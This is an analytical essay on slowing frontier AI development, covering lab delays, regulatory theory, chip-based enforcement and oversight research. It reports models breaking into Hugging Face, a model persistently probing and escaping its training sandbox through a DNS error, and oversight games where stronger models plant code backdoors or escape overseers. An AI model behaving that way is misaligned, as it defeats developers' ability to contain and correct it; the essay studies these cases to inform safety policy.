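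OpenAI promises a firmer response than Anthropic. At the Critical level, it promises to halt development, as it does for biological weapons, while the High level requires only better security. Anthropic promises to delay development only under certain conditions. It also plans to keep records of all its critical development work, use AI to search them for problems, and publish a risk report with outside review.

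### Measuring the speed of research

Evaluators could find out how much AI speeds up research by testing one part of the research process, such as choosing experiments. They could give a model and human experts the same open-ended problems and compare how much computing power each needed to reach a given result.

Such a test would leave a lot out. The evaluators would have chosen the problems, and choosing a problem worth solving is a large part of a research leader's job. Nor would a twofold gain in one step make a whole laboratory twice as fast. Suppose that half the time between one model and the next goes on training runs that nobody can shorten, and that AI makes everything else twice as fast. The new total is

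0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75

of the old one, so models arrive about 1.3 times as fast.

Estimates for a whole company take such bottlenecks into account. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports METR's finding, published in November, that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI as they would without it. Although this seems very close to Anthropic's threshold, the company decided in July that this kind of comparison was not enough by itself. To meet the acceleration test, progress must also be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. The comparison is also hard to check, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would progress if its staff worked without AI.

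Another possible sensor is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a graph of a closely related measure that shows progress speeding up markedly over the past year or so. He proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity and stay within them until they can understand and monitor AI to a specified standard.

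Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, is a poor guide to what a model can do, and doesn't reflect any improvement from later training. Nobody knows how low it can go. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that developers could game a perplexity limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They would accept such a limit as one measure among several.

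Outsiders have also had less access to this sensor than to others. According to the forum critique, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 named external evaluators for biology and cybersecurity, but none for self-improvement. The critique suggests an independent test with a fixed limit. Developers would halt once models succeeded half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. The two-month limit is fairly arbitrary, as the critique admits, but at least everyone would know it in advance.

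### The delays of 2026

OpenAI slowed development in the summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and the company found that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. It immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let work resume gradually. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release.

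OpenAI kept the largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August under new security rules and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that this had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks".

Anthropic delayed an earlier stage, pretraining, which is the first stage of building a model and the one in which it learns from vast amounts of text. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's reasons, which were to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. UNN reports that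 Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, and that it had moved staff to safety work and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, would like the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

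Outsiders can verify little of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and that the company decides what counts as safety research. The post's one reason for believing in the delay is that Anthropic had already told prospective investors about it in October, in a document where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's products, meanwhile, kept appearing on schedule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called such slowdowns a good first step, but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

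### How much time the delays bought

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that a six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and assumes that Anthropic's other research and development continues. Staff can meanwhile keep improving training methods and existing models, and the next pretraining run benefits from what they learn. Lifland thinks capabilities would be postponed slightly longer than the model estimates.

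The same project's model gives waiting periods more effect, because they apply to one new model after another. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also used it to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The first two columns of results in the table are Lifland's and the last is theirs:

| Wait before research use | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
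|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. His figures for the longer wait assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. He calls that assumption generous, and a company could easily argue that a minor update was not a new frontier model.

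Gould and Bostock explain that even the longer wait achieves so little because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The waiting period, which Amodei has called a "control rod", works more like a reactor's delayed neutrons, because it lengthens the time between generations. Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only as long as it cannot grow without them. Similarly, a waiting period works well only if research depends on the newest model, and at present it apparently does not.

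Anthropic's delay is still useful despite the estimate of two to three days. Work on safeguards for the delayed model, such as better protection of its weights, gains the full six weeks because the model will not exist until later. Preparations outside the company, such as repairing hospitals' software, gain almost no time because their deadline depends on when anyone's model becomes dangerous.

### The theory of speed limits

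In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) use a model of one firm and one regulator to study whether limiting speed is a good way to regulate a risky technology. In each period, the firm chooses a level for the technology, such as how widely to deploy it. The level can never fall. More of the technology either helps society or harms it, and nobody knows which at the start.

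The firm and the regulator can learn about the technology's effects by expanding it, which is irreversible, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits. Waiting reveals some effects, such as those that take years to appear. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it cares more about gains, or less about losses, than society does. Formally, if society's payoff is *v*, the firm's is *g*(*v*), where *g* is increasing and convex with *g*(0) = 0.

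An adaptive speed limit caps the technology's level in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as it learns more. The firm pays no penalty if it stays at or below the cap, and an infinite penalty if it goes above. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case, across all the ways in which the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have within the model. A simplified example with a single decision shows why a cap is enough. Suppose that a technology will bring society a gain of 10 if it is good and a loss of 10 if it is bad, and that the firm receives the whole gain but suffers only half the loss. If *p* is the probability that the technology is good, society benefits on average when

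10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* > 1/2

while the firm benefits when

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* > 1/3

If the firm thinks the probability is 40%, it wants to expand when it should not, and the cap limits the damage. If the firm holds back, it must think the probability is below a third, and society would want it to hold back too, so the regulator doesn't need to push a reluctant firm. Most of the difficulty in the full proof is in showing that this still holds when the firm may be waiting to learn more.

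A second theorem covers regulators that can revise their policy later. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among the policies with the best worst case, the adaptive speed limit is the only one a regulator would never later have good reason to replace. This matters for AI because any rule written now will probably come up for revision within months. The results also hold if society can use the extra time to make the technology safer, for example by developing vaccines.

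The model assumes away some of the hardest problems in AI. The firm never breaks the limit because the penalty is infinite, the regulator always observes the level the firm has reached, and there is no rival firm or country. The firm's payoff also has to rise and fall with society's, which may not be true of a company that can win a race by doing something harmful. The assumption of irreversibility fits published weights better than a hosted model, which its developer can withdraw. Koh and Sanguanmoo give a good reason to prefer a cap to a tax if enforcement works, but they leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone could enforce them.

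### Enforcing a limit through chips

An outsider can enforce a limit on the pace of AI development only by measuring something, and computing power is the best candidate. Perplexity and test scores come from the developer, but chips are physical objects that someone has to make, sell and power, and a data centre with 100,000 of them is hard to hide.

One option is to cap the computing power a company uses for AI research, while leaving it free to serve customers. Lifland thinks such caps are more promising than blocking models that reach a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. The cap would have to fall over time as methods become more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's example, the same amount of computing power does nine times as much after two years.

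The simplest way to enforce a cap is to inspect companies' records and compare them with their chip purchases and electricity use. This needs legal powers but no new technology. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could now require domestic companies to slow down with "essentially no further preparation", though preparation would help. That is plausible for a rough limit on a handful of companies. A precise limit would be harder to enforce because reinforcement learning consists largely of a model producing answers, which uses chips in much the same way as serving customers. Inspectors would therefore have to examine what the company was running.

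Chips could also help to enforce a limit. For example, a chip could prove roughly where it is by sending a signed reply to a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This would help to find smuggled chips, but it would not reveal what they were being used for.

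Recent AI chips can already produce signed proof of their identity, mainly so that cloud customers can trust the hardware they rent. Engineers designed this feature to protect customers' data, not to stop an owner from cheating. Researchers have defeated similar protections by opening the machine, which an owner can also do.

A stronger control would make a chip slow down or stop unless an agency kept renewing its licence. This could enforce a limit even in a country that refused inspections, at least until somebody disabled the mechanism. But it is the least ready control, because designers would have to build it into new chips, and the millions already in use would lack it. The licensing system would also be an attractive target for attackers, since anyone who took control of it could switch off computers that hospitals and banks relied on. For the next year or two, regulators would have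 to enforce a limit mainly through inspections and records.

### What delay costs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right about AI, even a few months' delay would mean that many people die who could have been saved. A pause can also delay safety work. OpenAI's new security rules interrupted some safety and alignment research, although the company moved that work to the new environments first.

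Amodei rejects a complete stop partly for this reason and partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He still wants companies to slow down, since he thinks risk prevention needs time to catch up. These positions are consistent because a few months spent fixing known weaknesses could be very valuable, while further delay would be less useful if developers had nothing useful to do with the time.

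Competition makes it hard for one company to act on this judgement by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies might prefer to slow down together, but each does better by continuing whatever the others do. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

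Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it promises to delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it promises to delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless, which is probably the most dangerous case and may well be the most likely.

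The argument about China depends on Chinese developers keeping the same pace if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It argues that Chinese companies learn from American models, reuse methods that American companies have already proved, and sometimes obtain American chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. Restrictions that slowed American companies would leave Chinese companies less to copy, so they would probably shrink the US lead but not eliminate it.

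On these figures, a six-week delay across the American industry would leave a lead of about five months, even if Chinese companies did not slow down at all. A delay of several years would exceed even the 13 to 14 months. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risks of superintelligence very small, so he concludes that a slowdown that long would probably require an agreement with China.

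## Building a regulator before the capability is mature

Slowing down helps only if people can use the extra time to build regulators. There is an argument that they often can't:

- A good regulator needs a model of what it controls.
- Nobody can model a capability well while it is still immature.
- So nobody can build a good regulator for a capability until it has matured.

If this is right, every dangerous capability will arrive before its regulator, and delay will postpone the dangerous period without shortening it.

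The good regulator theorem supports the claim that a regulator needs a model only for optimal regulators. An adequate regulator just has to distinguish between situations that call for different responses. A sprinkler can put out a fire without any information about how it started, but a filter that has to let a vaccine researcher through and stop a terrorist needs much more information. The argument that a regulator needs a model is therefore strong only when the regulator has to make fine distinctions.

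### Learning from accidents

A reader of Shovelain's post pointed out that people usually learn about safety from injuries. In 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state introduced boiler rules in 1907, and American engineers later wrote a national code. Accidents like this showed engineers how boilers fail and which dangers were worth the cost of preventing. The reader asked what would keep regulators focused on the critical risks without that experience.

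Rare catastrophes provide little experience to learn from. If a technology has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of getting through 20 years without one is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so two decades without a disaster would be only weak evidence of safety. OpenAI accepts in its *Preparedness Framework* that experience with past models is not enough for such risks, and that developers may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

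People can sometimes learn from small accidents instead of large ones. The break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage, and OpenAI used it to improve its monitors. But this works only if the small failures come first and have the same causes as the large ones, which nobody can assume about an engineered virus.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a wider version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could have planned its streets to keep cars out, but nobody knew what cars would do to it. By 1960 the effects were clear, but people already lived in suburbs that depended on cars.

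Collingridge's dilemma is that people know too little about a new technology to control it well, and by the time they know more, they have lost much of their power to change it. With AI the loss can be sudden, since a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct if they proved wrong, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. By that standard, a developer who is unsure about a model should host it instead of publishing its weights, and should start with a few users.

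### Safety levels left open

Anthropic faced the knowledge problem when it wrote its first safety policy in 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. It hoped to define those levels once it better understood what the models could do.

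Anthropic gave up that plan in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set requirements for two levels beyond current capabilities, while the new one sets them only for the next level. Anthropic now considers it "overly rigid" to specify safeguards further ahead. It instead recommends that, at certain thresholds, every developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but it does not commit to meeting this recommendation alone.

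Asking for an argument partly avoids the knowledge problem. The developer has to show that the risk is low, but nobody has to decide years ahead which filters or locks will keep it low. But engineers can't start building an argument the way they can start building a filter. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which gives its engineers something more definite to work on, though the goals are not binding.

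Ignorance was only part of the reason for the change. Anthropic also cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, that found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights is "currently not possible". Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would require very costly safeguards or even a pause.

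OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards. This is a sensible rule for a danger that nobody, including OpenAI, understands yet, but somebody still has to recognise when the model has reached that level.

In July 2026, people disagreed about whether the attack on Hugging Face met OpenAI's Critical threshold. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain much better how the threshold worked. The article also included the view that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. The definition had seemed fairly precise in 2025, but it was ambiguous when people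 tried to apply it to a real attack.

When Astra came close to the threshold in August, OpenAI was still working from a document that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still had safeguards it considered sufficient in under four weeks. It could move this fast because it was building on existing safeguards, which it had strengthened with each launch since releasing its first model with High cyber capability in February. For Astra, it added encryption for saved versions of the model, stricter isolation and new refusal training. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

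In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical threshold, with the safeguards it had built for Astra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the April 2025 framework still applied. So OpenAI had working Critical safeguards before it had revised the framework that was supposed to define them. This counts against the strict form of the argument, because the company built a regulator while its understanding was still incomplete. Whether the regulator is good enough is less certain, since 8.5% of those tests still got past the model's own refusals and OpenAI relies on filters and monitors to catch those.

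### Controls that need little knowledge

Isolation and halting are general controls. The same measures can contain models with different capabilities, because they work without a detailed understanding of what a model can do.

OpenAI has built a system called Control Room for halting research jobs. According to the technology site IT Home, it can stop further output from a job within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI put it in the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to design a separate off switch for each experiment. It will work just as well on next year's models, provided that they run on the same infrastructure and cannot tamper with it.

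Isolation depends more on the capability. OpenAI reports that when its earlier models met the limits of a sandbox, they stopped and returned to the user. A newer model built for long tasks often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. The same barrier that had been strong enough for the earlier models was no longer strong enough.

In September 2026, a model got past its isolation during training and reached the internet through an error in the DNS settings. OpenAI then paused for 11 days. It could do this without a theory of why the model had acted as it did, but it had to be willing to lose the time.

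General controls such as isolation are most useful early on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes different protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, and IT Home reports that it trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees start using a model, the model may get access to the internet and to the company's code and internal messages, and OpenAI then relies more on alignment and monitoring. Isolation gives the developer time to study a capability before anyone depends on it, but it cannot replace more specific regulators because customers want models that can reach the outside world.

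### Weak overseers and strong models

Researchers can also use existing models to study a future capability. They mainly want to know whether people will be able to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. When this work began, no such systems existed for most tasks, so researchers had a weak model supervise a stronger one.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a strong model on answers from a weak one, mistakes included, and measured how much of the gap between the two it closed:

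(strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose a weak model gets 60% of questions right, and a strong model gets 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model instead gets 72% after training on the weak model's answers, it has closed (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 60% of the gap. With an adjusted training method, a GPT-4 model supervised by a GPT-2-level model came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Results were much poorer when the models had to learn which answers people prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires.

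The strong model in that experiment was not trying to deceive anyone. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested the harder case by having models play four games in which one player tries to defeat the other's oversight. They gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

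1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11. But a model that is 400 points better in general may not be 400 points better at a particular game, so Engels and colleagues measured how the ratings in each game rose with general ability. They used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseer is 400 points weaker in general.

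| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gains more from greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseer | 9.4% |

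The result for Debate looks much better than the others but is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The estimates also cover a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so three checks that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. A chain can still be better than one large step if each small step is much safer than the large one.

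These success rates are far too low to justify relying on such oversight alone. The games are also simple, and the models were deceptive because they were instructed to be. The experiment is still useful to someone building a regulator, because it shows which kinds of oversight are likely to get worse as models improve. In Backdoor Code, for example, the stronger models won more often because more of their flaws worked, not because they were better at hiding a working flaw.

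Newer experiments have made a weak overseer's job easier. In *FormalJudge* (2026), an AI judge only extracts simple facts from the record of what an agent did, and logic software checks whether those facts amount to deception. Ordinary AI judges were more easily misled as the agents got larger. With the logic software, even a judge with 7 billion parameters did well against agents with 72 billion. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises an answer without having to solve or grade the task, and a strong model revises the answer. This improved results on tests of reasoning and alignment, though it presumably works best if the strong model uses the criticism honestly.

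Researchers can partly model an immature capability by measuring trends in today's models and extending them, but they can't predict a new kind of behaviour from those trends. For example, even extensive testing of models that stopped at the limits of a sandbox would not have shown how to contain a model that kept trying to get out.

### Adding safeguards early

A developer can also add safeguards before it knows whether a model needs them. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards even though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later concluded that it had been able to meet the standard at a reasonable cost.

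Starting early also gave Anthropic time to improve its filters. Laboratory studies had still not produced a clear answer by February 2026, so waiting for one would have delayed the start at least until then.

OpenAI took a similar approach to cyber capability. On a hacking exercise, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI then began planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level. The first model it treated as High came about two months later.

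In both cases the company already knew roughly which safeguards it wanted and was unsure only whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. Acting early makes sense under that kind of doubt, but it doesn't help a developer who has no idea what would work. Anthropic could switch on its filters early, but nobody had invented protection against the most capable states.

### Strict rules that loosen later

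In the 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and had to regulate the technology before they understood it. Nobody knew whether a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could spread cancer. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and researchers generally complied.

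In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed rules in 1976. The rules set four levels of laboratory containment and required riskier experiments to also use weakened bacteria that were very unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. Creating such bacteria took much longer than people at Asilomar had expected.

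Scientists then tested the dangers they had feared. In one experiment, under the strictest containment, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The DNA was far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its rules substantially in 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care.

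The strict early restrictions had drawbacks, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later considered them unjustified. But they did not seriously hold back the field, and human insulin made by bacteria was on sale in the United States by the end of 1982. A few years of excessive caution seems acceptable when nobody could have known in advance that it was excessive.

This approach suits AI less well. NIH could enforce its rules by withholding money, and few companies had much to lose from a delay. Biologists could also test the danger directly, whereas AI models sometimes behave differently because they are being tested. An AI company that decides when to relax its own safeguards also profits from relaxing them.

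OpenAI has still tried a version of it. It expected Astra's safeguards to obstruct users more at launch than it ultimately intended, and it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI then released GPT-6 Cyber to selected security customers on 5 November and opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every customer approved for advanced security work. It planned to give those approved customers GPT-6 Cyber within weeks.

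OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, which is a good reason to widen access. But NIH relaxed its rules after it had experimental results, whereas OpenAI announced its timetable for widening access on the day of the release, before it could have learned much from customers' use of the model. A timetable set that early is safe only if the company is prepared to abandon it.

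### When the work has to start

Even when people know how to build a regulator, they have to begin early enough. Suppose that a capability doubles every *d* months, that building the regulator takes *L* months, and that measuring the capability takes *m* months. The work then has to start *L* + *m* months before the capability reaches the dangerous threshold. The capability will double (*L* + *m*)/*d* times in those months, so at the start it is only

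2^(−(*L* + *m*)/*d*)

of the threshold. If building takes 12 months, measurement takes 3 and the capability doubles every 5, this is 2^(−15/5) = 1/8. For a model that becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour tasks, the work has to start when models can complete 5-hour tasks.

Measured progress has been somewhat faster. METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. At that rate the fraction is 2^(−15/4.3) ≈ 0.09, or one eleventh, and the work has to start at about three and a half hours. The next table shows how the starting point changes with the doubling time and with the speed of the builders:

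| Doubling time | 12 months to build, 3 to measure | 4 months to build, 2 to measure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13% of the threshold | 44% |
| 4.3 months | 9% | 38% |
| 3 months | 3% | 25% |

How early a developer must start depends heavily on how fast it can build. OpenAI's quick work on Astra suggests that a developer that already has isolated computers, trained filters and a monitoring team may need only four months to adapt them. A developer starting from nothing would have to begin while its models still looked harmless. To have fifteen months to build before it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra, OpenAI would have had to start in early May 2025, about three weeks after it published the framework that left the safeguards for that level undecided. If it had waited for its first High model, it would have had about six months.

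The formula assumes steady growth, but progress can be uneven, as when a score jumps from 27% to 76% in three months. Automated research could also shorten the doubling time while the work is under way. Nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, either. If the true threshold is half as high as people think, they have one less doubling time to prepare than they planned for.

The formula also treats building as a single job that can begin at any time, which ignores the knowledge problem. Suppose 8 of the 12 months go on general work, such as isolation and account checks, and the last 4 go on tests that need a model at least half as capable as the dangerous one. If capability doubles every 5 months, such a model appears 5 months before the threshold. If the developer spends 3 months measuring it before starting the tests, only 2 months remain for 4 months of work, and the regulator is 2 months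 late however early the general work began. To avoid this gap, the developer can start the tests without waiting for the measurements, or hold back the next model.

Defences outside the company have a later deadline because the capability takes time to spread. In the original example, an adaptation buffer of six months would cut the lead time from 15 months to 9, so the work could start at 2^(−9/5), or about 29%, of the threshold. The extra time helps a hospital that needs to repair its software, but not the developer, whose own model is dangerous from the first day.

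A developer can use the calculation by choosing a lower capability level as the signal to start. OpenAI's framework has such a signal for automated AI research. By the time a model reaches the High level in this category, the company wants to have made significant progress on the large safety and security investments it will need at the Critical level. It has to forecast when a model will reach High to know when to begin that work. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version hardly mentions forecasting, although the earlier one suggested that OpenAI would predict when models would reach its thresholds and prepare in advance.

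## Who should build and run the regulators

Someone has to pay for building a safety regulator and decide when it should act. If the developer does both, it decides when its own product is too dangerous to sell. Independent evaluators and government agencies have less reason to be lenient, but they can't see as much of what happens inside an AI company.

### What each operator can see and stop

Developers see more than anyone else because they hold the weights, the logs and the unreleased models, and can read a model's internal activity. They can also stop a model on their own computers quickly, in OpenAI's case within 35 seconds of a command. But they cannot stop a rival's model or recall weights they have published, and they lose money whenever they stop their own models.

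Independent evaluators such as METR see only what a developer shows them. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, for example, could not query the main model. An evaluator who finds a danger can tell the developer and perhaps the public, but cannot switch anything off.

A government can demand evidence and halt a company within its territory if the law gives it those powers. It may also know things that companies do not, such as how nuclear weapons work. New laws take years, but an agency that already has suitable powers can act within days. Governments do not depend on developers' profits, but a government may be a developer's customer or want its own companies to beat China's.

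| | Developer | Independent evaluator | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Everything on its own computers, little of its rivals' work | What the developer shows it | What the law lets it demand, plus classified information |
| What it can stop | Its own hosted models | Nothing directly | Any company within its territory, if the law allows |
| How fast it acts | Seconds to days | Weeks | Days with existing powers, years if it needs a new law |
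| How independent it is | Barely, since stopping costs it money | More so, but it needs the developer's cooperation | Free of the profit motive, but open to political ones |

These strengths suggest a division of labour. Developers have to run any control that must act within minutes, because nobody else can. Somebody else should define what counts as a failure, because a developer could pass by setting itself an easy test. Only a government can force an unwilling developer to stop.

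Dividing the work means a warning can get lost between the people who detect a danger and the people with the power to act. This happened to the warnings from engineers who understood the risk to Challenger. An evaluator's finding is much more useful if people have already agreed who must respond to it and by when.

### How independent the evaluators are

An evaluator who needs a developer's permission to examine its systems has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Anthropic tries to limit this problem in its rules for external reviewers of its risk reports. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and nobody working on the review may have a relative, partner or housemate there. Reviewers read nearly everything the company removes from the public version. They have 30 days to comment, and they may publish criticism as long as they do not reveal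 confidential information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose its board, must approve the reviewers.

These are good rules, but Anthropic has to commission a full review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report on a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy still decide whether to go ahead. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review.

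Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

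The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company complained about the way of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Nobody outside the company can tell from this which account is right. A developer has legitimate secrets, including security details that would help someone steal a model, and an employee could mishandle them while talking to an evaluator in good faith. But the developer also decides what is sensitive, and an evaluator is looking for what the developer has not disclosed. Whatever happened, other employees now have a reason to tell METR less. A written agreement on what evaluators may ask and what staff may answer would reduce that risk, especially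 if an outsider settled disputes about it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic promised in its earlier policy to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it separated what it would do alone from what it recommended to the whole industry. It argued that the danger to society depends on the actions of all developers.

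Invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that a careful developer's models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and a careless developer's carry 3%. If the risks are independent, the total is

1 − 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 4%

If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3%. But the careless developer may then win the careful one's customers and researchers and face less pressure to match its safeguards. The pause has made the world less safe if the careless developer's risk rises to 5%, but it was still worthwhile if that risk rises only to 3.5%. So the argument depends on how rivals would respond, which is very hard to estimate, and the company making the estimate profits if it concludes that it should not pause.

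Anthropic still promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match it, but would not necessarily delay anything.

These promises all require good evidence about other companies, and Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. Two developers could each be willing to slow down if the other did, yet both continue because neither can see what the other is doing. Evaluators with access to both companies could help, even without the power to stop a model.

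The policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to use its rivals as an excuse for taking risks. If the company wants to go ahead with something risky mainly because other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Trust have to approve the risk report. Anthropic also has to explain how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to encourage government action.

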